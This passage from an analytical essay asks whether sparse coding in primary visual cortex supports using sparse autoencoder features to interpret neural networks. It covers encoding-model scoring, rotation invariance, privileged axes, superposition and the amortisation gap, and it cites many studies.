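The two accounts of V1 conflict less than titles such as "Barlow versus Hebb" suggest, because they describe different things. The size and shape of manifolds determine which distinctions a later neuron can draw with a weighted sum, while a dictionary describes which elements, or atoms, combine to produce the response to a particular image. Because atoms can overlap, a population can have an eigenspectrum with hundreds of important components and still encode each image with a few atoms from a dictionary of thousands, so finding ten strong modes in V1 does not mean that V1 has ten features.

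The two accounts do compete when each is offered as complete. A purely geometric description cannot explain why particular neurons are tuned as they are, or why inhibitory neurons contribute differently. A dictionary of independent atoms breaks a continuous variable into pieces and leaves out which pieces are neighbours. Comparing the atoms can recover the order, since those for angles of 40 and 50 degrees point in similar directions, but this adds geometry to the dictionary.

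Advocates of sparse features can point out that edges also differ in position, width and contrast, and that a photograph contains many of them at once. A sum of a few elements describes such an image more naturally than one smooth surface does. This is a sound argument that elements combine sparsely, but it doesn't require each element to be a single direction. Each could be a small manifold, such as a circle of orientations for one place in the visual field, with only a few of the many manifolds active for any image.

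The recordings fit this mixed description at least as well as a dictionary of separate directions. They therefore don't support the third premise, that the content of V1's code is its sparse elements rather than its geometry. Evidence from V1 gives some reason to expect few elements to be active at a time, but much less reason to expect each element to be a single dictionary atom.

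## What predicting V1 responses reveals about a model's units

Researchers usually test a description of V1 by building a model and checking how well it predicts recorded responses. The fourth premise is that a model that predicts V1 responses shares V1's units. If this premise were true, and a network's sparse features predicted V1 responses well, V1 would probably contain those features too.

### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

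An encoding model predicts a neuron's response to an image from the activations of an artificial network. To build one, researchers show the same images to an animal and the network. The network's activations form a matrix $X$, with one row per image and one column per unit, and the neuron's responses form a list $y$. Researchers then use linear regression to find weights $w$, one per unit, that bring the weighted sums $Xw$ close to $y$.

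A layer can have thousands of units, and with that many weights an ordinary regression would fit the noise in the recordings. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which minimises

$$\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Researchers choose its strength $\lambda$ by fitting the weights on some images and checking the predictions on others.

The final score is computed on images left out of the fit, usually as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes this scoring on Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks against recordings from monkeys. The score for a brain area is the median correlation over its recording sites, here 88 in V4 and 168 in the inferotemporal cortex (IT).

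Even a perfect model's predictions would not reach a correlation of 1 with the recorded responses, because neurons' responses are noisy. If the image accounts for variance $S$ in the responses and noise for variance $N$, the highest possible correlation is $\sqrt{S/(S+N)}$. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by repeating images. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) estimates it for recordings from the IT of two macaques, using 100 images shown about 30 times each. The median ceiling was 0.71 in one animal and 0.83 in the other, so a correlation of 0.6 would be a better result in the first animal.

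### Why every basis gets the same score

Suppose a researcher replaces the units with mixtures of units. A matrix $A$ describes the mixing, so the new activations are $XA$. If $A$ is invertible, another matrix $A^{-1}$ undoes the mixing, and

$$(XA)(A^{-1}w)=Xw$$

As with the readouts that Foldiak and Endres discuss, the same predictions can therefore be made from either the units or the mixtures, using different weights. Least squares finds the best of these predictions, so the score is the same in both cases, as long as there are enough images to determine the weights.

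For example, let a neuron's response be $3a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two units. Define $p=a+b$ and $q=a-b$. The same response is $2p+q$, because $2(a+b)+(a-b)=3a+b$. If $a$ detects vertical edges and $b$ detects horizontal ones, the first formula describes a neuron that mostly prefers vertical edges. The second describes a neuron that combines the total amount of edge with the difference between the two orientations. Both formulas predict the same response to every image, so they get the same score on any recording.

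Ridge regression removes some of this freedom. The sum of squared weights is $3^2+1^2=10$ for $a$ and $b$ but only $2^2+1^2=5$ for $p$ and $q$, so the penalty favours the second pair, but only because $p$ and $q$ are larger quantities. Dividing both by $\sqrt2$ leaves a rotation combined with a reflection, which preserves lengths, and the penalty is 10 again. Stretching the units therefore changes the ridge penalty, but rotating them does not.

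Other methods do depend on the axes. One penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours predictions that use few units. Another matches the neuron with the single unit that correlates with it best. The table compares these methods for the example, assuming that $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

| | Units $a$ and $b$ | Rotated units $p/\sqrt2$ and $q/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|
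| Best least-squares prediction | $3a+b$ | the same |
| Ridge penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 4.24 |
| Correlation with the best single unit | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Both basis-sensitive measures favour $a$ and $b$ here, but they would favour the rotated units for a neuron that responds as $2a+2b$. They can therefore provide evidence about which axes suit a set of neurons.

The derivation covers only a layer's outputs. Suppose two units compute $\max(a,0)$ and $\max(b,0)$, and a researcher rotates the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $p$ and $q$ before the threshold is applied. The units then compute $\max(p,0)$ and $\max(q,0)$, and no weighted sum of these equals $\max(a,0)$, because the functions bend along different lines. The filters that a model applies before a nonlinearity therefore affect how well it can predict V1 responses.

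Sparse coding coefficients are nonlinear functions of the image. If a sparse coding model predicted V1 responses better than a model with other nonlinearities, that would be evidence that the responses are close to weighted sums of its coefficients, but it would not show that each neuron corresponds to one coefficient.

### How well models predict V1

*Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (2017) reported an early deep-network result, an average correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual responses across 355 V1 neurons, against a ceiling of 0.851. A linear model reached only 0.008. The network explained 36% of the variance, half of the about 72% that a perfect model would have explained. It predicted orientation-selective neurons, which textbook accounts already describe, better (0.60) than the others (0.49).

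Han, Poggio and Cheung compared 15 networks on Brain-Score in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023). The networks had very different designs, but their scores were almost the same in areas beyond V1, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Scores differed more in V1, where the three best networks were all VOneNets, which are designed to imitate known properties of V1.

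The VOneNets' lead shows that adding biological detail to a model can raise its prediction score. This fits the point about nonlinearities, because V1-like processing changes which functions of the image a weighted sum can produce. The lead is not specific evidence for sparse coding, because many learning methods produce V1-like filters.

Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI, notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026) that networks explain only about half of the variance in the responses of inferior temporal cortex (IT), a higher visual area, and that scores have barely improved in ten years. He cites work in which networks that classify images with more than about 70% accuracy predict IT worse than less accurate ones do, so better performance on a task does not reliably make a network's responses more like the brain's.

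A model's size is also a poor guide to how many parts the brain uses. A press release from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) describes models of macaque visual cortex that beat competitors by more than 30%. Benjamin Cowley and his colleagues then compressed them to about a thousandth of their size. The small models first extract edges and colours and then combine them, and they include a group of V4 neurons that prefer dots. Networks that differ about a thousandfold in size therefore appear able to model the same neurons.

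### Testing the method on known networks

It is hard to know whether a prediction score picks out the right model of a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew. They used six candidates:

- three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18);
- CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, meaning that activity can feed back into earlier steps;
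- a vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information across the image;
- MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing image patches and mixing features.

Each network in turn served as the target. The candidate with the same architecture had usually started from different random weights, so it was not an exact copy, except for MLP-Mixer, where the weights were identical. Han and colleagues recorded the noise-free responses of 3,000 units from each target layer and used ridge regression to predict those responses from each candidate's layers. The 3,200 images showed synthetic objects, as on Brain-Score.

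For most layers, the right architecture had the highest median score, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong one scored highest. In one case, CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet18. A researcher who trusted the score would have concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections, which it lacks. For many other layers, the right architecture's lead was not statistically significant.

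AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better, and Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with other networks. AlexNet is unlikely to be as similar to a monkey's brain as to a second AlexNet, so two networks with the same design can probably learn responses different enough to keep the score well below 1. A high score by current standards therefore doesn't show that two systems work in the same way.

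Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similarly two layers' activations vary from image to image and needs no fitted weights. It identified the right architecture for every target, though some wrong ones came close. But CKA, like ridge regression, gives the same result after any rotation of a layer's activations, so it would provide no evidence about which axes matter even if it identified the architecture perfectly.

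The images made a large difference. Han and colleagues measured it with an identifiability index,

$$\frac{s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}}+\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the right architecture and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. If the right one scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.14. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than a set of 135 images of texture and noise, even for early layers. Brain-Score used such textures and noise for V1 and V2, so its images for V1 were among the least suited to telling models apart.

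In a further test, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as models of three targets, none of which was among the candidates. The scores of the two groups overlapped in most layers. For one target, ResNet34, the groups did not differ significantly in 6 layers when scored by regression and in 7 when scored by CKA. A comparison of one convolutional network with one transformer could therefore make either architecture appear to fit better, depending on which two were chosen.

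These experiments were easier than experiments with real recordings, because the targets had no noise and the right architecture was usually among the candidates. Han and colleagues estimate that matching the coverage of real recordings would leave only 1 to 200 units per layer, instead of 3,000. They hope natural images and larger recordings will help, and CKA did separate the architectures more clearly when they included every unit. But better data would not remove the ambiguity between a layer's units and their rotations, because that ambiguity follows from the algebra.

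### Predicting the model from the brain

Ordinary encoding models also fail to penalize a network for parts that don't help predict the neurons. If a network represents $a$ and $c$ but a neuron responds only to $a$, regression sets the weight of $c$ to zero and predicts the neuron perfectly. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2026) therefore also tested how well neurons in macaque IT predict a network's units. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict.

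SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the images included 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic scenes, and 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions of the same objects. Kohitij Kar, the senior researcher, says in the article that comparing one monkey's neurons with another's did not produce this imbalance. The parts of the networks that matched the brain were also better at predicting behaviour.

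In this test, the spread of scores across units can depend on the choice of axes even when the average does not. Suppose $a$ and $c$ vary equally, and neurons predict $a$ perfectly and $c$ not at all. After a 45-degree rotation, each new unit is half $a$ and half $c$, so the neurons explain half of its variance. The average score is one half before and after the rotation, but the original units score one and zero, while the rotated units both score one half. Comparing the spread for a network's own units with the spread for randomly rotated units would show whether the network's own units separate what it shares with the brain from what it does not.

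The comparison between monkeys follows the same logic as the test proposed in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025). According to Jia's summary in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), that paper argues that researchers should judge a model's match to a brain against how well brains match one another. This gives a meaningful target for a score, but what the score is evidence of still depends on the measure. If the measure is linear regression, a model could match a brain as well as another brain does and still have quite different units.

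Jia's own study, on language, shows why such scores also need controls. It compared language models with brain recordings in 414 prediction tests, and 196 improved on a simple baseline. None passed when Jia also required them to beat stricter controls, such as random features with the same number of dimensions or the model's own features shifted in time. The method could detect real similarity, since it found agreement between repeated recordings from the same dataset. The result is limited to these recordings, but random features are a sensible control in vision too.

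Researchers can also test a model by using it to control neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes using models to generate series of images meant to drive a monkey's neuron at 11 different firing rates, some far outside its usual range. Models that had predicted responses about equally well differed in how precisely they could control the neurons. Control is a harder test than prediction of whether a model computes the right function of the image. But it does not identify the model's units either, because a model rewritten in another basis computes the same function and would generate the same images.

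### Matching single units

A more direct test is whether the same axes recur in different systems. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) looked for such "privileged" axes in several kinds of brain data and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. It found axes that were consistent across individuals, across networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Its measures also distinguished between models that standard scores rate about equally.

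The method matches each unit or neuron in one system with the single unit or neuron in the other that correlates with it best. A researcher finds the pairs with one set of stimuli and measures their correlations with a second set, then randomly rotates one system's responses and repeats the matching. Because the rotation leaves the geometry unchanged, a drop in the correlations means the original axes fit better than random ones.

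Khosla and colleagues report that privileged axes have practical advantages, such as requiring fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring. This supports part of the case for sparse coding, since it suggests that a brain benefits from the particular axes that let it work with less activity. It also counts against the strongest version of the geometric view, according to which the tuning of single neurons is arbitrary.

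Two papers offer theories of why different systems would arrive at the same axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task and gives the Gabor-like tuning of V1 neurons as an example. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that some axes improve performance because nonlinear activation functions treat each unit separately, so rotating the network would change what it computes.

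Language models show a much weaker effect. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applied the matching test to 12 models from six families. It studied the residual stream, the running activation vector to which each layer adds its output. The stream's coordinates do not each pass through their own nonlinearity, as units in other parts of a transformer do, so it was unclear whether they would be privileged at all.

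The models processed 627 sentences that people had read in a brain scanner. The researchers compared the models with one another and with voxels in the brain's language areas.

| Comparison | Average correlation, original axes | Average correlation, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One language model with another | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Language models with the brain, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
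| Language models with the brain, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons between models and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. They also matched linguistic properties, such as grammaticality and the emotional tone of words, better than random axes did. When de Varda and colleagues trained a linear readout for each property, its weights concentrated on fewer units with the original axes.

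The advantage of the original axes came mostly from training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 after training.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best matches. It matched other models and linguistic properties far better than the original axes did, and voxels somewhat better. They therefore call the axes of language models "partially canonical". They note that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in sensory cortex and convolutional networks, and suggest that language may require each unit to help represent more things at once.

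These results support analyzing a vision network through its own units, whereas the sparse-feature view uses dictionary atoms. If the network's units are already close to the best axes for comparing it with sensory cortex, there is less reason to replace them. The case for atoms is stronger in language models, where the original axes fall well short of the best ones. But this gap does not show that SAE atoms would close it, because the best rotation has only as many axes as there are units, while an SAE usually has many more atoms. De Varda and colleagues also point out that a privileged axis doesn't have to represent a single feature.

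### Comparing networks after undoing superposition

A defender of sparse features can argue that matching units understates the similarity between networks in superposition, because two networks might represent the same features but mix them differently across their units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the matching score. If each unit of one network represents one feature and each unit of the other mixes $n$ features equally, the best correlation is $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.58 for three features. If one network pairs features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, matched units share only one of their two features and correlate at 0.5. Recovering the features perfectly in both networks would raise the score to 1.

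*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows mathematically that superposition lowers regression scores as well. When a network represents more features than it has units, no inverse matrix can recover the features, so the argument that all bases give the same score does not apply.

The earlier example of three features at 120-degree angles in a two-unit layer shows the size of the effect. Suppose a neuron responds only to the first feature, and the three features vary independently and equally. The best weighted sum of the two units is then two thirds of the projection onto the first feature's direction. It explains two thirds of the neuron's variance, and interference from the other two features accounts for the rest. If only one feature is present at a time, setting negative projections to zero removes the interference, and the prediction becomes perfect.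 An SAE applies this kind of threshold, so its features could predict a brain's responses better than the model's original units can.

Longon and colleagues first tested the idea on small networks with 8, 16 or 32 units, trained to represent 64 known features that were each present 10% of the time. Networks that started from different random weights did arrange the same features differently, and the best match was below 0.5 for almost all units. Replacing the units with SAE features raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units, and nearly to 1 for the largest. It lowered the score for networks with 8 units, perhaps because the two networks had room for few features and represented different ones.

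Results in full-sized vision networks were mixed. In a deep layer of ResNet50, SAE features matched better between two training runs than units did, but in an intermediate layer they matched worse. In a vision transformer, SAE features matched better in both layers, with a larger gain in the deeper one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the simpler features of intermediate layers may already be fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. If so, an SAE should help least in the layers that most resemble V1.

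They then used regression to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Replacing units with SAE features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in one participant, with similar results for three others. The SAEs had learned from the networks alone, without brain data. However, the scans came from high-level visual areas, not V1.

This is the best evidence so far that sparse features have something in common with the brain that a network's units lack. But an SAE also gives the regression many more predictors, and because of the threshold they are not just weighted sums of the units. For comparisons between networks, Longon and colleagues used untrained SAEs to control for size and sparsity, but they acknowledge that a trained SAE might still improve predictions by constructing new representations rather than recovering the network's own. When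 they used SAE features for both networks in a regression, the scores usually fell below those for the original units, which they attribute partly to the two SAEs' errors adding up. A regression score, even a better one, also does not show that a voxel corresponds to one atom.

### Matching atoms to voxels

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched single atoms to single voxels. They trained an SAE on every layer of six vision models, with 16 times as many atoms as the layer had dimensions. For each voxel in areas from V1 to the regions that respond to faces, scenes and words, they looked for the atom whose activity across photographs was most similar to the voxel's. The brain data came from eight people who each viewed thousands of images.

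The best match had a similarity of 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best atom's similarity averaged 0.24 across voxels and people, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. Chance matches from searching so many atoms can't explain this average, because with 9,000 images the best of a million unrelated candidates would reach only about 0.05. Encoding models that combined many activations averaged 0.34, so the best single atom reached about 70% of their similarity. The matches also made sense, since the atoms that best matched face regions responded to faces and those that best matched word regions responded to words.

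However, Mao and colleagues calculated these similarities before applying the SAE's threshold, when an atom's activity is still a weighted sum of the units and is not sparse. The matches are therefore evidence that some directions in the network resemble some voxels, but not that the sparse activations do. A search through 16 random mixtures per unit might also find good matches, and the units themselves might do nearly as well. Because a voxel pools many neurons, even an excellent match would not show that an atom corresponds to a single neuron.

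A convincing version of this test would use recordings from single V1 neurons. On new images, atoms would have to match these neurons better than both the network's own units and an equal number of random mixtures with the same threshold. Without that result, the success of encoding models in V1 supports the claim that networks and cortex compute similar functions of an image, but not the fourth premise, that they share the same units.

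## How far the analogy from cortical neurons to dictionary features holds

The fifth premise is that what holds for neurons in V1 also holds for directions in artificial networks. This premise would need its own argument even if the other four were secure, because of the change of roles that Templeton and colleagues mention in a footnote.

### One equation with two sets of roles

| | Sparse coding model of V1 | SAE |
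|---|---|---|
| Data to reconstruct | Brightness of the pixels in an image patch | Outputs of the units in a layer |
| Atom | A pattern of light and dark | A direction in activation space |
| Coefficient | The response of a V1 neuron | The activation of an SAE feature |
| Can researchers measure the coefficient without the model? | Yes, with an electrode | No |

The analogy holds only if V1 corresponds to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) comes close to this view when it describes Olshausen and Field's result as a case of superposition in visual data. In that description, features overlap in the image, where several edges and textures contribute to the brightness of a single pixel, and V1's neurons separate them. The network layer under study then corresponds to the image, and V1 corresponds to a tool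 that researchers added rather than to a part of the network.

Physiologists could compare Olshausen and Field's atoms with real receptive fields (see the last row of the table), and the comparison showed that the atoms were too narrowly tuned and too short. If an SAE distorts a network's features in a similar way, researchers have no recorded features they can use to detect the error.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) gives reasons to expect such distortions. It shows that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and a dog activates both with a strength of 1. Describing the dog with those two atoms takes a total activity of 2, while a single atom halfway between them takes only $\sqrt2$,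 or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a separate atom for dogs and an "animal" atom that is inactive for them, even though the network represents every dog as an animal.

### Single units as the literal counterpart

If we take the analogy literally, the counterpart of a V1 neuron is a unit in the artificial network, since both are physical parts of the system that researchers can record from. The success of sparse coding in V1 would then lead us to expect each unit to represent one feature, which is a reason to study units directly rather than replace them with dictionary atoms.

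Vision networks give this reading some support, because their individual units are close to the axes that best match the networks with sensory cortex. But researchers turned to SAEs because so many units are polysemantic, especially in language models. The sparse coding model of V1 doesn't account for such units, because it assigns one atom to each neuron. A neuron that responded to several unrelated patterns would be evidence against the model.

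An argument from V1 to SAE features therefore has to extend the analogy by assuming that recorded neurons mix features, as artificial units do, and that a dictionary can separate those features. This works only if cortex also represents features in superposition.

### Expansion and superposition

The anatomy of V1 suggests the opposite of superposition, in which a network has fewer units than features. V1 has far more neurons than the thalamic relay that supplies it, and Olshausen and Field's 1997 model reflects this by using more atoms than its input has effective dimensions.

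In the layer with two units and three features, each unit's output mixes contributions from several features. If a sparse coding model like that of V1 took these two outputs as its input, it would have three neurons, one for each feature. An area that expands its input can give each feature its own neuron, but a layer in superposition has too few units to do so.

Expansion doesn't rule out superposition, because the features could outnumber the neurons even in a large area. Klindt and colleagues think the world most likely has more possible latent variables (the underlying properties that produce the data) than visual cortex has neurons. This is plausible for the visual system as a whole, which must handle any object an animal might meet. It is less obvious for V1, where each neuron covers a small part of the image and most respond to simple patterns. A count of V1's features would also depend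 on how one divides up continuous properties such as orientation.

Language models also contain expansions. In each transformer block, the MLP layer (a set of units that process the activation vector at one position in the text) is usually several times as wide as the residual stream. MLP layers therefore resemble V1 in this respect more than the residual stream does. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, partly because it is smaller and training on it takes less compute.

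### Looking for superposition in the brain

Only a few studies have looked for superposition in biological recordings. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues introduced an automatic measure of how easily people can interpret a direction in activation space. In both artificial networks and biological data, they found directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons, and took this as evidence that the brain may use superposition too.

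The result suggests that single neurons are not always the best axes for describing a population, but it does not establish that there are more features than neurons. A population with as many features as neurons would give the same result if each neuron mixed several features. A rotation could then separate the features without extra dictionary atoms.

The word "superposition" also has a looser meaning in neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that neurons typically encode several concepts in superposition, and describes DUNL, a sparse method that he and his colleagues applied directly to neural recordings. DUNL models a neuron's activity over time as a sum of a few response shapes, each starting at particular moments with a particular strength. It separated the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience.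 The group also used it on thalamic neurons during whisker stimulation and on the olfactory cortex.

Here, superposition means that several responses add up in one neuron. SAEs require superposition in a different sense, with more features than neurons. The result does not support this, because it shows two components spread over many neurons. None of these recordings came from visual cortex. Ba also asks whether components that people have to label afterwards are the true ones.

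*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applied an SAE to POYO+, a transformer that infers what a mouse is seeing and doing from recordings of its visual cortex. The SAE decomposed the transformer's activations rather than the activity of the neurons themselves. It rewrote each 64-number vector from the final attention layer using 192 atoms, and the best version allowed 20 of them to be active at once.

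For their main analyses, Freeman and colleagues used V1 recordings from mice watching gratings drift in eight directions at five temporal frequencies. POYO+ identified the direction correctly about 45% of the time, and the frequency about as often. Inserting the SAE lowered both figures by about 5 percentage points, still well above chance (12.5% for direction and 20% for frequency). The typical atom responded to about 40% of the combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90% for the typical number in the original vectors.

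Freeman and colleagues then switched off selected atoms. Removing those tuned to one direction mostly impaired decoding of that direction. Removing those associated with SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, lowered the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not significantly affect accuracy for another inhibitory type. They explain that accuracy did not fall further because some atoms carried information about both types.

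These experiments are good evidence that an SAE can help researchers interpret a decoder, but they provide little evidence about V1's own code. POYO+ was trained to predict the direction of the gratings, so atoms tuned to direction may reflect that task. It wasn't trained to recognise cell types, but cell type is a property of the recorded neurons, not something V1 encodes about an image.

*Disentangling Superpositions* leaves a similar gap because it also applies the sparse decomposition to a model. It extracts sparse atoms from the model's embeddings and uses them to predict brain responses.

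A direct test would train a dictionary on recorded V1 responses, using more atoms than there are neurons. Existing recordings are poorly suited to this. Stringer and colleagues recorded far more neurons than they showed images, so a dictionary larger than the population could give every image its own atom. A digital twin could supply responses to a million images, but researchers would again be decomposing a model rather than V1.

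### Pressures towards sparseness

The pressures towards sparsity also differ between brains and artificial networks. In a brain, spikes and wiring use energy and space, which favours axes that need few active neurons, although spreading information across neurons helps protect it from noise.

Training an artificial network usually doesn't penalise strong activity directly, because the loss depends on the network's output. Many networks use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Like the ridge penalty in an encoding model, this sum stays the same if we rotate the activations and adjust the weights to match, so it doesn't favour sparse axes. An activation function that sets negative values to zero silences some units, but how many depends on the learned weights, and the residual stream has no such function.

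When interpretability researchers call networks sparse, they usually mean the features rather than the units. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), for example, calls inputs "feature-sparse". Superposition tends to make the units' activity less sparse. In the two-unit layer, if the first feature's direction lies along the axis of one unit, each of the other two features activates both units even when it is the only feature present.

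Only a few of the world's possible contents are present at once, and this can lead to opposite kinds of representation. A system with plenty of neurons, where each spike uses a lot of energy, can give each feature its own neuron and keep most neurons inactive, while a system with few units and no penalty on activity can blend features together in the same units. How sparsely V1 neurons fire is therefore a poor guide to whether a language model's activations consist of sparse features.

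### Repeated competition and a single pass

The coefficients in Olshausen and Field's model compete, whereas an SAE computes all of its coefficients in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE's approach as amortised inference, meaning that it learns one function to approximate the sparse code for every input instead of solving a new problem each time. The amortisation gap is how much worse these approximations are than the best sparse codes.

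The two-unit layer shows how the gap arises. Its three directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, add up to zero. If the first two features each have strength 1 and the third is absent, the activation vector is $d_1+d_2$, and its projection onto $d_1$ or $d_2$ is ½ rather than 1.

Repeated inference corrects the error. Setting the first coefficient to ½ and subtracting $\tfrac12 d_1$ from the vector leaves a remainder with a projection of ¾ onto $d_2$, so the second coefficient becomes ¾. Updating the first in the same way gives ⅞, then the second becomes 15/16, and both approach 1 with further updates.

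No choice of weights lets a single pass get all these cases right. Let $w$ be the encoder's weights for the first atom. The output should be 1 for $d_1$ alone, and still 1 when either of the other features is added, so

$$w\cdot d_1=1,\qquad w\cdot d_2=0,\qquad w\cdot d_3=0$$

But $d_1=-(d_2+d_3)$, so $w\cdot d_1$ must also be 0, a contradiction. Adding a constant of 1 to the output would fix these cases, but the atom would then also respond when only the second feature was present.

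*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no standard SAE encoder can recover every sparse code exactly if there are more features than units and at least two features can be active together. To handle all pairs correctly, the weighted sum for each feature must not depend on any other feature. This requires $N$ dimensions for $N$ features, and the layer has fewer.

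The theorem concerns the worst case. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results in which one-pass encoders recover most codes with high probability if the codes follow a suitable random distribution and the encoder starts close to the right dictionary. The theorem also does not apply to encoders with more layers.

They therefore measured the gap on artificial data with 16 known features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than those from an SAE. Sparse coding did better than SAEs in nearly all the settings they tried. In a larger test with 1,000 features and 200 dimensions, they trained the encoders on the true codes, and an encoder with an extra layer beat the standard one by slightly more than in the small test.

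O'Neill and colleagues' results on a real language model were less favourable to competition. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. They then asked GPT-4o to explain 500 features from each dictionary and tested how well the explanations predicted where the features were active.

| Encoder | Active atoms per token | Median score of explanations |
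|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, one pass | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One pass with an extra layer | 31 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps of competition | 19 | about 0.6 |

O'Neill and colleagues found that the method most like the V1 model used the fewest atoms when they ignored extremely small activations, but its features were no easier to explain than the standard SAE's. They suspect they had not trained it well enough. The extra layer helped far more, although it has no special connection with V1.

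The type of inference also affects which atoms a dictionary learns. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that one-pass SAEs favour atoms at nearly right angles to each other, because a single pass works reliably only when atoms overlap little. They built an SAE that chooses atoms one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the input before choosing the next. On images of handwritten digits, it learned atoms that overlapped more than those of one-pass SAEs, though the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. It also reconstructed the digits better with the same number of active atoms.

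V1 has many neurons with overlapping tuning, such as edge detectors for neighbouring orientations. In the sparse coding model, these units compete to represent an image. A standard SAE's encoder has no such competition, so it could miss groups of overlapping features in a network. But we can't assume that cortex does better by competing, since sparseness in rats rose under anaesthesia, when the competition hypothesis predicts a fall.

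The fifth premise therefore fails as a general rule. Taken literally, the analogy supports analyzing a network's individual neurons rather than dictionary features. The extended version of the analogy depends on superposition in V1, for which there is no direct evidence.

### A case that needs no biology

Sparse features may still be the right units for reasons unrelated to V1. Klindt and colleagues make the most ambitious argument of this kind, the journal version of which is *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026).

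They start from latent variables $z$, such as the presence of an elephant or the colour pink. An unknown process $g$ turns these into an image or text, and a network $f$ turns that into an activation vector:

$$y=f(g(z))$$

Both $g$ and $f$ can be highly nonlinear. The argument then has three steps:

1. Training makes the combined map from $z$ to $y$ linear, so each latent variable has a fixed direction. This is an identifiability result, meaning that it determines how much about hidden variables we can recover from observations. Here we recover them up to an unknown linear mixing.
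2. If few latent variables are active at once, sparse coding can undo the mixing.
3. Since nobody knows the true latent variables, tests of whether people can interpret the recovered features serve as a check.

The first step relies on a theorem that if a classifier with a linear final layer reaches the lowest possible classification loss on data of a certain kind, its activations are a linear function of the latent variables. The second step relies on the compressed-sensing condition that the number of dimensions exceeds roughly $k\log(n/k)$, for $n$ features with at most $k$ active.

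For 16,000 features with 20 active, this is $20\times\ln 800$, or about 134 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The formula approximates the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 20 features from 16,000, so it roughly measures how many combinations of active features must be distinguishable from the activation vector. Doubling the number of features adds only about 14 dimensions, while doubling the number active at once raises the total to about 240.

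By this standard, real models have enough dimensions. The SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 used about 36 of its 16,896 atoms per token, which requires about 220 dimensions, and the residual stream has 768. But both atom counts come from an SAE trained to be sparse. The true numbers of features and active features are unknown, so the calculation shows only that the SAE's description is consistent with the theory.

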